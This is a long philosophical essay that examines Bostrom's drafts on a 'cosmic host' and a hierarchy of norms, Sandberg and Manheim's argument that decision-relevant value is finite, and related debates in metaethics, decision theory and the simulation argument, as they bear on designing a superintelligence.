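# Ethics at cosmic scale: Bostrom's hierarchy of norms, Sandberg and Manheim's limit on value, and what they ask of a successor intelligence

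## What ethics at cosmic scale asks

Ethics at cosmic scale is moral reasoning about a universe that may hold civilisations far older and more capable than ours. One imagined case raises most of its problems. A young civilisation, still living on a single planet, is about to launch machines that will travel to nearby stars, copy themselves there, and eventually settle other galaxies. The makers will have few chances to change the instructions later, because the machines move at close to the speed of light and a correction sent a century after launch would start a century behind them. So the makers must decide beforehand how the machines should behave, including whether they may mine a moon where simple life grows. The home planet's law permits the mining, but some older civilisation that the makers have never met, and may never meet, may expect newcomers to leave living moons alone.

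Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, has written two drafts on whose standards the machines should follow. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), he conjectured that communities nest inside larger communities, each with its own norms, perhaps up to a "cosmic host", the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of everything that exists. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he argued that humans have reason to make any superintelligence they build respect that host's norms, if it has any.

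The makers also need to know how much value their choice can affect. In *The Upper Limit of Value* (2021), Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher who worked at the same Oxford institute, and David Manheim, a policy researcher, argued that physics makes this amount finite. Manheim told readers of his summary that they meant only value relevant to decisions. He allowed that unreachable parts of the universe may be infinite, but thought this would not change any decision anyone would make. The makers need a finite amount to compare their options, because if the machines would bring about infinite value on either plan, sparing one moon would add nothing to the total.

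The makers of a successor intelligence could settle whether the value at stake is finite without settling whether to follow their own norms or those of a cosmic host, and vice versa. But the two lines of work disagree about beings we can't reach. Members of a cosmic host may well live where none of our machines could ever arrive. Bostrom thinks such beings could still have a claim on our conduct, whereas Sandberg and Manheim count only what we can influence as relevant.

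### Three unfinished texts

None of these texts is a finished position. Sandberg and Manheim conceived theirs at a Global Priorities Institute conference, after a presentation by the philosopher William MacAskill, and released it as a preprint. Manheim asked for criticism when he announced it, and he conceded in the discussion that they should probably qualify more clearly what they meant by influenceable value.

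Bostrom's two papers are rougher, and he lists both as working papers in his *Curriculum Vitae*. The 2022 text is version 0.9 of a draft, with forty-four numbered remarks and ten questions for future research. One question is how his approach deals with infinities, which is close to the problem Sandberg and Manheim had taken up a year before. The 2024 text is version 0.5 of a manuscript, written as an outline, and Bostrom says he has not tried to cover every factor that bears on the decision.

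The 2024 argument is an outline and leaves steps unstated. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critical essay on LessWrong, reconstructs it as a series of assumptions, each dependent on the ones before it. First, advanced civilisations must be rational in some useful sense. Some of them must also be able to coordinate and must hold stable preferences about very large regions. Some of those preferences must bind us, or at least give us prudent reason to comply. Finally, a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Any doubt about whether advanced civilisations are rational therefore extends to all the later assumptions.

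Philosophers sought a morality wider than humanity long before these drafts. Immanuel Kant held in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the moral law must bind all rational beings, not only humans. Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that from "the point of view of the universe" one individual's good matters no more than another's. Kant derived his law from reason and Sidgwick took his principle to be self-evident, so neither needed to know whether anyone exists beyond humanity. Bostrom does need to know, because his cosmic norms come from whoever actually exists.

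### Norms, rankings and moral facts

A norm here is a standard of conduct that members of a community expect of one another and back with praise, blame or sanctions. Doctors, for example, expect one another to keep patients' secrets, and a doctor who gossips about them loses colleagues' respect and perhaps a licence. Bostrom treats morality, law and custom as broadly the same sort of thing, with no sharp borders between them. All three regulate conduct, though he suggests that people meet a breach of custom with disdain and a breach of morality with anger, while formal institutions enforce the law.

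*What can we say about the cosmic host* classes a rule as domination rather than a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it with negligible effort, as when an occupying army imposes a curfew. This matters for Bostrom's proposal because he defines the cosmic host by its dominance. A being could meet that definition and issue only commands, so the existence of a host would not establish that cosmic norms exist. Bostrom himself thinks there probably is a host, but only that there may be norms.

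In his hierarchy of norms, Bostrom orders communities by what they contain, as a country contains a town. He is not ranking civilisations by worth, or ranking goods, as someone does who says that no quantity of blueberries could make up for one human life. A national constitution stands above a town's bylaws, but the townspeople don't count for less than other citizens. Bostrom does write of humanity's "present inferior status" beside the members of the host, but the inferiority he goes on to describe is one of knowledge and power.

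Bostrom has not offered an axiology either. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, use that term for a theory of how to rank outcomes and risky options morally. A simple axiology adds up the value of every life and event and gives every location the same weight. Sandberg and Manheim's question is much closer to this kind of theory, since they ask how large the values in any such ranking could get.

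Talk of norms raises an older dispute about whether moral claims state facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives the example of someone who says that Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise. Moral realists think the speaker is trying to report a fact, just like someone who says that Nyx is a black cat, and that some moral claims succeed in doing so. Anti-realists reject this view for different reasons. Non-cognitivists think the speaker is expressing an attitude or putting pressure on Nigel, not reporting a fact. Error theorists think the speaker is trying to report a fact but fails because there are no moral facts, just as claims about phlogiston failed because there is no phlogiston.

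Realism also comes in a weaker and a stronger version. Minimal realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses the term, is just the denial of non-cognitivism and error theory. Robust realism adds that the moral facts are objective. Bostrom suspects that the debate may divide the possibilities in the wrong places. He takes a society's moral norms to be its patterns of praise and blame with the plain errors removed. If the facts about those patterns are definite enough, he says, moral realism may be true on some definitions and not on others. That seems right about his own position, which meets the minimal definition. Whether it also meets the robust one depends on what "objective" requires, because facts about praise and blame depend on minds, even if no single person's opinion determines them.

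This dispute has practical consequences for the makers of the machines. If moral facts are objective, an older civilisation may know more of them, as it may know more mathematics, so its view about living moons is evidence about whether the mining is wrong. If morality consists of norms, that civilisation's norms could be part of what makes the mining wrong. If error theory is true, the makers have no moral reason to mine or to refrain, though they might still prefer not to anger a powerful neighbour.

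### Capability and reach

A technologically mature civilisation has most of the capabilities that physical law allows. One is the ability to make von Neumann probes, like the machines in the opening case, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material. Bostrom lists efficient probes among the capabilities a cosmic host would probably have, along with the ability to simulate vast numbers of histories like ours. Humanity is far from this stage. Bostrom describes us as mostly powerless beyond the crust of one planet, and not very powerful on it.

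A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. A civilisation can have a superintelligence without being technologically mature, and Bostrom addresses his advice to people who may soon be in that situation. They would settle the superintelligence's character when their civilisation had barely begun to travel in space, and the superintelligence would then develop the probes.

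The speed of light and the expansion of space limit how far those probes could get. The part of the universe that our actions can ever affect, called the accessible universe, is smaller than the part we can see. We see distant galaxies by light that left them billions of years ago, and the expansion of space has since carried many of them so far away that a probe leaving today at almost the speed of light would never reach them. More galaxies move out of reach as time passes, so a later launch could reach fewer of them.

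Bostrom uses "cosmos" to mean everything that exists, including any other universes. He takes seriously the possibility that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations. Sandberg and Manheim argue that the accessible universe, which is far smaller than Bostrom's cosmos, is finite in volume, in time and in the information it can store. Because these claims differ in scope, both could be right, which removes some of the apparent conflict between the main texts.

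### Choosing without contact

If no signal can pass between two civilisations, it is hard to see how either could give the other a reason to do anything. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers one possible answer, but decision theorists disagree about it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players sit in separate rooms, and each may cooperate or refuse. Both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse, yet each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a version in which the players are psychological twins, who think alike and know it, to distinguish two ways of judging an act. Evidential decision theorists look at what the act indicates. A twin who cooperates has strong evidence that the other is cooperating too, so these theorists favor cooperating. Causal decision theorists look at what the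 act causes. They favor refusing, because nothing that happens in one room affects the other.

Both camps multiply the utility of each outcome by a probability and add up the products. They differ over which probability to use:

- Evidential: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)
- Causal, in one standard version: EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

Here EU(A) is the expected utility of an act A, S ranges over the possible states of the world, and U is the utility of an outcome. P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A. "A > S" means "if the agent were to do A, S would hold".

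The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle, which Robert Nozick presented to philosophers in 1969, that shows how much the results can differ. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor has forecast that the agent will take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor has forecast that the agent will take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes. For an evidential theorist, the opaque box alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while both boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. A causal theorist replies that the million is either already in the box or not. If q is the probability that it is there, the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q.

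People who take one box point out that they end up richer. Causal theorists answer that Newcomb's problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a compromise, in which a rational person should cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes a forecast, even though taking one box is irrational after the forecast. This is relevant to designing a successor, because designers choose dispositions. But the compromise works only where the forecast responds to the disposition. It doesn't help the twins, because by causal reasoning one twin could train for years to become cooperative without changing the other's choice.

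Two civilisations in galaxies that no signal can connect are in the twins' position if they make decisions in similar ways, which is a lot to assume about minds with separate origins. If they do, an evidential theorist in one civilisation can treat its restraint towards a moon that has life as evidence of similar restraint in the other. A causal theorist would see no reason for restraint in this, because neither civilisation can affect the other.

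## How local norms could sit inside a cosmic moral order

Bostrom's account of cosmic norms starts with people learning to predict one another's anger. Each person builds a mental model of the others, which she uses to foresee when an act would anger somebody who found out about it and to recognize occasions to be angry herself. Prediction is harder when people have allies. A man who cheats his neighbour may also have to face the neighbour's brothers, so he has to predict their reactions too.

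Within a group, these expectations become norms through explicit or tacit agreement. Powerful and prestigious people have more say in which norms the group adopts. The norms also require members to punish offenders, for instance by gossiping about them or shutting them out, so members may also blame someone who keeps trading with a known cheat.

Members then argue about whether somebody broke a norm, and sometimes about what the norm is, and they try to win with facts, logic, persuasion and allies. Moral philosophers can help by putting an unspoken norm into words, marking out its scope or showing what it implies for a new case. In principle, all of that is inquiry. Replacing a norm takes more than inquiry, in Bostrom's view, because a coalition strong enough to make the change has to want it.

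A group can end up with norms that harm it. A few members may adopt a new norm and spread it by blaming selected targets, a process Bostrom calls norm invasion. Others may join in because supporting the norm makes them look good. A group can also misjudge where a norm will lead. "Help anyone in need!" may serve a village well until the villagers start reading it literally, or meet many strangers they could easily help. Some groups shame anyone who questions a norm, which protects bad norms as well as good ones. But Bostrom thinks many reforms that look like improvements would make things worse.

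People also come to care about norms for their own sake. A child who at first shares toys to avoid a scolding may grow into an adult who shares when nobody is watching. Bostrom calls this process "intrinsification", in which people may eventually value something for itself because it reliably led to rewards.

### Why the idealisation must be short

Bostrom takes a society's moral norms to be the rules that would describe its members' reactions after a slight idealisation. The extrapolation distance is how far this idealisation goes. He thinks that asking people to recite their norms would produce the wrong list, because people misdescribe what they believe, and that recording whom they actually condemn would too, because some of their condemnation rests on mistakes.

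Suppose a village condemns a healer because it believes she poisoned the well, when waste from a tannery upstream contaminated it. The villagers stop condemning her once they learn this, so their anger didn't show that she had broken a norm. They still have a norm against poisoning wells, since they would condemn anyone who did it.

Bostrom has two reasons for idealising. First, the corrected pattern is simpler and more systematic than the raw one, so a model of it predicts better than trying to track every outburst. Second, people who face criticism can often answer back, as the healer can by taking her accusers upstream and showing them the tannery. Bostrom suggests a comparison with grammar, and the parallel is close. A linguist who describes English leaves out slips of the tongue and rules that speakers recite but don't follow.

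The same reasons explain why the idealisation must stop early. Suppose the villagers also condemn the healer for working on the day of rest, this time with their facts right. Perhaps they would change their minds if they became far more intelligent, learned every non-moral fact and reflected for a million years. The healer can't bring any of that about, so knowing this won't help her predict or change their behaviour. In Bostrom's words, "you still get a bucket of filth poured over your head". The village therefore has a norm against working on the day of rest, even if its people would reject it after a million years of reflection.

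No precise length of idealisation marks the boundary, and the right length seems to depend on circumstances. A village that holds public hearings gives the healer a better chance to correct her accusers than one where a mob comes at night, so a short idealisation can remove more of the villagers' errors. The order of the corrections may also matter, if early ones affect how people respond to later ones. Bostrom leaves these details open, though he accepts that some moral questions may have no answer. He imagines a dissenter whose faith, and therefore moral opinions, differ from her community's. She may be wrong. The community may be wrong, if a slight idealisation would lead it to accept her theology and reinterpret its norms accordingly. If the community instead split into two roughly equal factions, there may be no fact about who is right. He adds that the dissenter could in a sense be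 right by higher morality, the norms of wider communities, even if her own community would never agree with her.

Because people internalise a model of the idealised norms, a villager may feel obliged to defend the healer even though he knows it will make him unpopular. Bostrom says this doesn't happen very often, which he thinks is probably good.

### The blue and the green communities

Bostrom's account has to allow for communities whose norms conflict. He imagines a community of blue people, B, with the norm "Favor blue people!" and another community, G, with the norm "Favor green people!" He thinks it could be right to favour blue people in B and wrong to do so in G, without contradiction. If a blue patient and a green patient both need treatment, a blue doctor should treat the blue one first and a green doctor the green one, and each doctor can agree that the other is behaving properly.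 Many professions already work this way, with ethical norms that don't bind outsiders.

Conflict arises when the norms cover everyone. Suppose B holds that everybody ought to favour B exclusively, and G holds the same about G. By B's norm, the green doctor now does wrong when she treats her own people first. If the communities meet, each will try to enforce its norm on the other. They also seem to disagree about a fact, and they can't both be right.

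Bostrom's answer depends on how much the communities interact. If they live fairly separately, members of B can say that their word "ought" gets its meaning from how B uses it. Then it is true that everybody ought to favour B. It is also true that everybody ought* to favour G, where "ought*" refers to what G's norms require. Members of B have little interest in what people ought* to do, unless they are anthropologists. The two claims don't contradict each other because "ought" and "ought*" mean different things.

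Philosophers have often objected to this move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) compares it to a case where one person calls something illegal, another person in a different country denies it, and both are right. If moral disputes were like that, it would be hard to explain why they looked like disputes.

If B and G are similar and interact a lot, separate vocabularies would be inconvenient, so Bostrom recommends treating the disagreement as real. The correct view is then whichever one would prevail under slightly idealised conditions. For example, if both peoples base their norm on the same prophecy, and an old manuscript shows that the prophet named the green people, blue believers would have to adopt G's view. If no correction of this kind would settle the matter, neither view prevails and both are wrong. The two norms in Bostrom's example mirror each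 other exactly, so without a manuscript it seems likely that both are wrong.

B and G would then have no norm for dealing with each other, and Bostrom thinks they should develop one. They could agree, for example, that doctors treat the sickest patient first whenever the two peoples share a hospital. This would probably take some compromise, though correcting errors or norm invasion might bring them closer to agreement. He also considers rejecting a norm if it can't serve morality's function, which is roughly to regulate and harmonise social life. But that wouldn't favour either B or G, because their norms serve this function equally well or badly.

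A moral realist should find this solution odd, because it makes the truth of the blue people's claim depend partly on how much they interact with the green people. Contact determines whether the two groups share a moral vocabulary. The problem is worse for civilisations that will never meet, since they are as separate as communities can be, and each is apparently free to use its own word "ought" and ignore the other's. Bostrom needs a further idea to explain why the norms of distant strangers would bear on us at all.

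### Communities inside communities

Bostrom also conjectures that morality has a hierarchical structure. He has in mind communities that sit inside larger communities, each of which can have its own norms, rather than the trivial hierarchy of general principles and more specific rules within any body of norms. A family or a professional society belongs to a civilisation, and a civilisation belongs to humanity. In the 2024 draft, he gives the Geneva Convention and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as expressions of global norms. A cosmic host might have established norms above these. The structure might also extend down to a single person, whose competing impulses may need rules to coexist.

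For example, the hospital rule belongs to a community that contains both the blue and green peoples. Each people can keep its own norms for its own affairs, while the joint rule governs their dealings with each other.

But placing smaller communities inside a larger one does not by itself give them shared norms. If norms are patterns of praise and blame, members of the larger community have to react to one another, or at least consider how the others would probably react. People in a hospital clearly do this, but it is hard to see how inhabitants of different galaxies could. Bostrom lists several ways in which a cosmic host might coordinate, from physical contact to the evidential reasoning that separated twins could use. If none of them works, the conjecture fails at the cosmic level.

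*What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes layers of a different kind. Some cosmic norms might bind only the most powerful civilisations, and narrower ones might bind comparatively backward civilisations such as ours. Its author thinks this fits Bostrom's hierarchy, but it does so only loosely. Rules that vary with a civilisation's power would be special rules within one body of norms, just as lorry drivers and cyclists follow different rules on the same road, though neither group contains the other. Bostrom calls this sense of hierarchy trivial.

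Real communities also overlap, as Bostrom acknowledges, and nesting can't always resolve the conflicts this causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a person whose religion and nation have opposite values on abortion to raise the question of which value is correct for that person. Neither group contains the other. A wider community could settle the question only if it contained both groups and had a norm about abortion or about which group should decide.

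### Extrapolation distance at the top

Bostrom thinks the extrapolation distance of a cosmic host's norms may be longer than that of our norms when measured from one starting point and shorter when measured from another.

The host's norms may be very far from a starting point such as present-day human opinion, perhaps as far as reflection can go. The host probably has access to superintelligence, so it may be able to work out what a million years of careful thought would lead to. Humans can't, which is one reason such distant conclusions play so little part in human norms.

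The host's own reactions may match its standards almost exactly. People fall well short of their own standards. They blame the wrong person and do things they condemn in others. Members of the host may have had far better judgment and plenty of time, in which case they would already have made the corrections that remain hypothetical for us.

Chess offers a rough comparison. A beginner analyzes little before moving, and she would often take the move back if somebody pointed out a threat. A strong engine analyzes far more, and its move rarely differs from the one its analysis recommends.

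This lets Bostrom use the same definition of norms at every level. A very long idealisation of human reactions doesn't give a human norm, because nobody will carry it out and the healer will still get the filth. If the host's members have carried it out, their actual praise and blame already reflect it, so their norms are only a slight idealisation away.

The argument depends on time and intelligence bringing conduct into line with ideals, but Bostrom's own account of how norms arise gives some grounds for doubt. Groups that shame people who question a norm can preserve a bad one for as long as the shaming works, and a superintelligence could make the shaming more effective. Bostrom mentions a possibility he calls optimistic-looking, in which early norms stay frozen, like the terms of a will, while further reflection finds better ways to accommodate everyone's wishes. He claims only that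 the gap between the host's judgments and its ideals might have closed.

### When the levels conflict

Bostrom thinks our local norms almost certainly don't fully match higher ones. We can't safely ignore the local norms, because local people enforce them, but the higher ones can matter too. He illustrates this with a company in which a worker reports to a junior manager, who reports to a senior manager. Only the junior manager can affect the worker directly, so the worker must pay attention to what the junior manager wants. But it can also be useful to keep track of the senior manager's preferences, because they influence how the junior manager will respond.

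Suppose the junior manager tells the worker to skip a safety check so that an order goes out on time, while the senior manager cares more about accidents than about deadlines. A worker who knows only the junior manager's wishes will skip the check. One who also knows the senior manager's wishes can predict that the junior manager will disown the instruction after an accident, and may be able to avoid following it by asking what the senior manager would think. The worker has further reasons to keep track of the senior manager's wishes if the senior manager can also fire people directly, or if the worker cares about how the company behaves.

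The example relies on a chain of influence. In the cosmic version, human society stands in for the junior manager and the host for the senior one, but no human institution now takes a cosmic host into account. Bostrom replies that local norms may still depend on higher ones. Local norms are idealised patterns of reaction, and a person accused of breaking a local rule can try to show that it has no authority because it conflicts with a higher one. A town council, for example, may back down when a resident shows that a bylaw violates the national constitution. He concedes that the argument will probably fail if it needs more than a fairly short extrapolation. This is a large concession because cosmic norms may lie further from human opinion than any others, and a human court would be unlikely to accept a defence based on the probable views of a galactic civilisation.

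Some conflicts between levels are easy to handle. The law permits the makers of the self-copying machines to mine the living moon but doesn't require it, so they could satisfy both the law and any cosmic norm against mining by leaving the moon alone. If their investors had a legal right to the ore, the makers would have to break either the law or the cosmic norm. Bostrom gives no rule for such cases, but he suggests that we may need to act like skilled diplomats, with heuristics such as "Render unto Caesar". Diplomats usually have the advantage of knowing what both sides want, though, while the makers know only what their investors want.

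### Does might make right?

If powerful people have more say in forming norms, and a slight idealisation of those norms gives moral truth, then the powerful seem to decide what is right. Bostrom raises this objection himself, asking whether his account comes too close to the line in Thucydides that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must.

Unequal power can shape a norm that looks fair. Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. The philosopher Gilbert Harman explained this difference by an implicit bargain between the rich and the poor. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but a strong duty to help would fall mostly on the rich, so the bargain would produce a firm rule against harm and a weaker duty to help. Lomasky, replying to Harman in *Relativism and Rights*, preferred an explanation from natural rights, which people have before they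 bargain over anything. If Harman is right, the stronger position of the rich shaped a part of morality that few people find objectionable.

Bostrom replies that norms protecting the weak may have arisen anyway, such as helping people in need, counting everyone's welfare equally, or giving everyone an equal say in how the society's norms develop. An elite faction might have offered the wider population such a norm in return for help against a rival, or altruistic people might have supported it. Those who care about the weak can also spend their own resources on them, whatever the norms require. Bostrom could have added that idealisation helps. If a caste system rests on the belief that the lowest caste feels less pain, correcting that belief would weaken support for the system.

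This shows that the weak may do well under norms that the strong have shaped, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Imagine a society whose rulers know exactly how much their slaves suffer, want to keep them, and have never needed their help against a rival. Correcting the rulers' factual beliefs wouldn't change their reactions, and the slaves' anger has no effect on what the society praises and blames. By Bostrom's definition, this society has a norm that permits slavery.

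Bostrom also suggests that higher morality may require some care for people in a weak position. But the objection is stronger at the cosmic level, because the host is by definition whoever's preferences dominate there. Even if pure domination doesn't count as a norm, many other arrangements give the weaker party only a little bargaining power. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, the more coercive an arrangement looks, the more our reasons to comply may be prudential rather than moral.

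Bostrom's remaining reply concerns the claim that if we had developed the norm "Might makes right", it would have been permissible to treat powerless people however we liked. He thinks this might be false, because "permissible" might be what the philosopher Saul Kripke called a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. "Water", for example, refers to H₂O, so if the rivers had held some other clear liquid, they would not have held water, even if everyone had called it "water". In the same way, "permissible" might refer to what our actual norms allow, even when we use it to discuss a society with different norms. People in the might-makes-right society could be correct to call such treatment "permissible", but they would mean something different by the word than we do.

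This reply defeats the claim about the imagined society, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer our norms, because people in that society could defend theirs in the same way and with equal success. Bostrom himself wonders what difference it makes.

The reply also fits badly with Bostrom's hierarchy. If "wrong" refers rigidly to what human norms forbid, then a cosmic host's norms determine only what is wrong*, and it is unclear why they should count as a higher part of our morality. Bostrom could answer that our moral words refer to the whole nested structure, including the host's norms. But then rigid reference offers no protection against a host with cruel norms, because the host would have helped to fix what counts as wrong.

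Contractarians, who hold that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement between self-interested people, have struggled with the same problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, if nothing constrains the bargaining, the outcome may follow the principle that John Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". If prior moral rules constrain it, then agreement isn't the source of all moral norms. David Gauthier responded by arguing that people will keep an agreement only if the bargaining starts from a fair position, one that nobody has reached by making others worse off. Critics object that even then, the agreement may leave out those who can neither contribute anything nor threaten anyone, such as severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

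Bostrom counts institutions, networks, AI systems and even the parts of a single person among the parties who shape norms. Contractarians usually imagine a single agreement, but he describes a negotiation that never ends, and so avoids David Hume's objection that our ancestors' consent doesn't bind us. But he has no equivalent of Gauthier's fair starting point, so the weak get whatever protection the negotiation happens to produce. Some contractarians accept a similar result for animals. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob makes an agreement with Jane only if she gives his dog moral standing, so the dog's standing depends on somebody with bargaining power caring about it.

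### An "ought" from social facts

Even if the powerful were always kind, a critic could object that facts about praise and blame don't settle what anyone ought to do. Saying that suicide is right for people under a certain moral code describes the code, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so people who reject the code can agree without accepting that suicide is right, which is a claim about what people may do. The Boston Review quotes the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's judgment that finding a place for ethics among non-ethical facts became the central task of twentieth-century Anglo-American moral philosophy.

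Bostrom acknowledges that he may seem to blur the line between describing and prescribing, and says this is because he doesn't start by assuming the line exists. His proposal is easier to defend as an identification than as a deduction. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O rather than deducing it from the meaning of the word, and the identification is justified because it explains how water behaves. If moral norms are idealised patterns of praise and blame, that would explain why people argue about facts when they argue about guilt, and why they feel remorse over things that nobody else knows about. It would also explain how talk about norms can guide action, since a member who tells her own community "this is wrong for us" is doing more than describing the norm, as an anthropologist would from outside.

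People who haven't internalised the norms are a harder case. Bostrom suggests that psychopaths may predict moral reactions more or less normally but lack the inner motivation to comply. A psychopath who is sure that nobody will find out can agree about what his community would condemn and still ask why he should care. Bostrom can reply that the psychopath is breaking a norm, and that the community's norms may even require him to have the motive he lacks, but it is hard to see what error Bostrom could accuse him of.

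A person who does care about morality can instead ask whether something is right even though her community's slightly idealised norms permit it. The hierarchy usually gives this question a clear meaning, since a wider community may have a norm against it, but no community is wider than the host at the top. Suppose the host's fully considered norms let older civilisations destroy younger ones for their raw materials. Most people would think it made sense to ask whether the host was right. But if cosmic norms constitute the highest morality, there is no further standard by which the host could be wrong. In the 2024 draft, Bostrom offers this constitutive view as only one of several possible moral grounds for respecting cosmic norms, and the others don't require the host's norms to make anything right. He also writes there of "moderately" idealised norms, where he had earlier written "slightly".

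### Ideal observers and relativists

Ideal observer theorists also define rightness by someone's reactions, but they use an imaginary observer. In Roderick Firth's well-known 1952 version, an act is right if it would be approved of by an impartial observer who knows every non-ethical fact and can vividly imagine every experience. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* remarks that it would be odd to disapprove of an act while believing oneself mistaken about the non-moral facts. The villagers would be doing this if they learned about the tannery and went on condemning the healer, so the remark also supports Bostrom's short idealisation. He idealises much less than Firth because he wants norms that help people predict and influence their actual neighbours.

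A cosmic host may resemble Firth's hypothetical ideal observer in knowing nearly every relevant fact, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require the host to be impartial, as Firth's observer is. A blue person can learn everything about green people and still favour blue people, and members of a host might likewise favour one another.

Relativists hold that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the practices of some group, and Bostrom's account of ordinary norms comes close to this view. Relativists have to say which group sets the standard. If they choose the reasonable and well-informed members of a society, they face a question raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about why the standard shouldn't come from a wider group, such as all reasonable and well-informed people. In Bostrom's hierarchy, the wider group can have its own norms, and so can each still wider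 group, up to the widest. Norms at the top would apply to everyone, as objectivists want, but they would still depend on how some beings react.

Some philosophers limit relativism by appealing to shared human needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Wong argues that more than one morality can be true, but that a true morality must suit human nature and promote both cooperation and individual flourishing. David Copp thinks every society needs to maintain its population and its system of cooperation from one generation to the next, and that justified moral codes will therefore tend to be similar. Wong's limits come from human biology and psychology and might not apply to another species, while Copp's could apply to any species whose societies have to replace their members.

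Bostrom relies on wider communities rather than on shared needs, as Wong and Copp do, so the reach of his highest norms depends on who else exists. If nobody exists beyond humanity, humanity's norms are the highest in the hierarchy, and a dissenter whom all of humanity would still condemn after slight idealisation has no higher norms to appeal to.

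## Whether far more advanced civilisations exist

Bostrom thinks there probably is a cosmic host, mainly because one could exist in several ways. We might be living in a simulation, in which case somebody is running it. The universe might be big enough to contain advanced civilisations, or other universes might contain them. There might be a god. Humans might build superintelligences that come to qualify as a host. Only one of these has to be true, so a host is more likely than any one of them alone.

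These possibilities involve very different hosts, though. Whoever ran our world as a simulation could inspect any moon in it, whereas a civilisation a trillion light years away could never learn that the moon existed. The makers of the self-copying machines would want to know which kind of host they were likely to face, and they can't work that out from the combined probability.

### Simulators

Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three claims is true. Nearly all civilisations at our stage die out before reaching technological maturity, or nearly all mature civilisations decline to simulate many histories like ours, or nearly everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. The reasoning is mostly counting. Suppose each civilisation has one unsimulated history, a fraction f of civilisations go on to simulate such histories, and each of these runs N simulations on average.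 Then the simulated share of all such histories is:

fN / (fN + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand ran a million simulations, fN would be 1,000 and 99.9% of the histories would be simulations. The simulated share stays small only if hardly any civilisations run many simulations, either because they die out first or because they don't want to.

The argument works only if a simulation could contain conscious people, which some philosophers deny. It also requires that people who can't tell whether they are in a simulation should estimate their chance of being in one by the share of people like them who are. Even then, someone who expects civilisations to destroy themselves can accept the argument and still think we are probably not in a simulation. Bostrom now says only that the argument gives the simulation hypothesis significant probability, which seems fair. Astronomy can't do much to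 settle the matter, because the simulators' universe may have different physical constants from the one we observe.

Simulators would have access to every part of our world, although their purposes might require them not to interfere. But they might not dominate the cosmos, because they could be a small research group in a universe that others control, or they could be living in a simulation themselves. Bostrom infers a host directly from the existence of a simulator, but this inference needs a further premise about how powerful the simulator is in its own surroundings.

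### A very large universe, and others

Bostrom points out that our universe is infinite if it meets three conditions. Space must be flat or open, meaning that it doesn't curve back on itself like the surface of a ball. It must be simply connected, unlike the space in some video games, where a traveller who keeps going straight returns to the starting point. And it must be homogeneous, with matter spread in much the same way everywhere. Such a universe would contain infinitely many civilisations, however rare they were, because it would have infinitely many regions, each with some chance of producing one.

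Cosmologists' measurements fit a flat universe, but they also allow a slight curvature that would make the universe finite, though still much larger than the part we can see. So the evidence is better for a very large universe than for an infinite one. Bostrom thinks a very large universe would probably be enough for far more advanced civilisations to exist, though nobody can check whether matter beyond the part we can see is like the matter within it. He is much less confident about the part we can see, where he says other civilisations are far from certain and arguably not even likely.

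Other universes would add places for civilisations to arise. Some theories of cosmic inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the early universe, predict a vast or infinite number of them. String theory also seems to allow a vast number of stable states of empty space, each of which might correspond to a universe with its own physics. But a theory that allows other universes doesn't show that they exist, and astronomers have observed none. As in a very large universe, many members of the resulting host could never meet.

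### Counting observers

The self-indication assumption (SIA) would make all these crowded possibilities more likely. Roughly stated, it is the principle that your own existence supports a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers the hypothesis implies. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two possible universes, one with 10 human-like civilisations and one with 10 billion. If the two seem equally likely otherwise, SIA makes the crowded universe a billion times more probable.

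Other philosophers reject SIA, partly because it practically guarantees that the universe is enormous or infinite before anyone has made any astronomical observations. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that it would make some bizarre theories hard to refute, such as a theory that every planet has an unimaginable number of copies on "other planes". Anyone who uses SIA to argue for a host has to accept these results or explain how to avoid them.

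Bostrom sets SIA aside in a thought experiment about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. In the thought experiment, a fair quantum coin flip determines whether a simulator arises, and any simulator would run vast numbers of histories like ours. For example, there might be one unsimulated history whichever way the coin lands, and the simulator would add a million simulated ones.

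If there is only one world, the simulator has a 50% chance of existing, so the chance that we are in a simulation is also about 50%. On the many-worlds view, both outcomes occur, each in a branch with half the total weight. The simulated histories then have a weight of ½ × 1,000,000, or 500,000, and the unsimulated ones a weight of ½ + ½, or 1. The chance that we are in a simulation rises to 500,000 in 500,001. Someone who accepts SIA would get this answer with a single world too, since SIA favours the outcome with a million extra histories.

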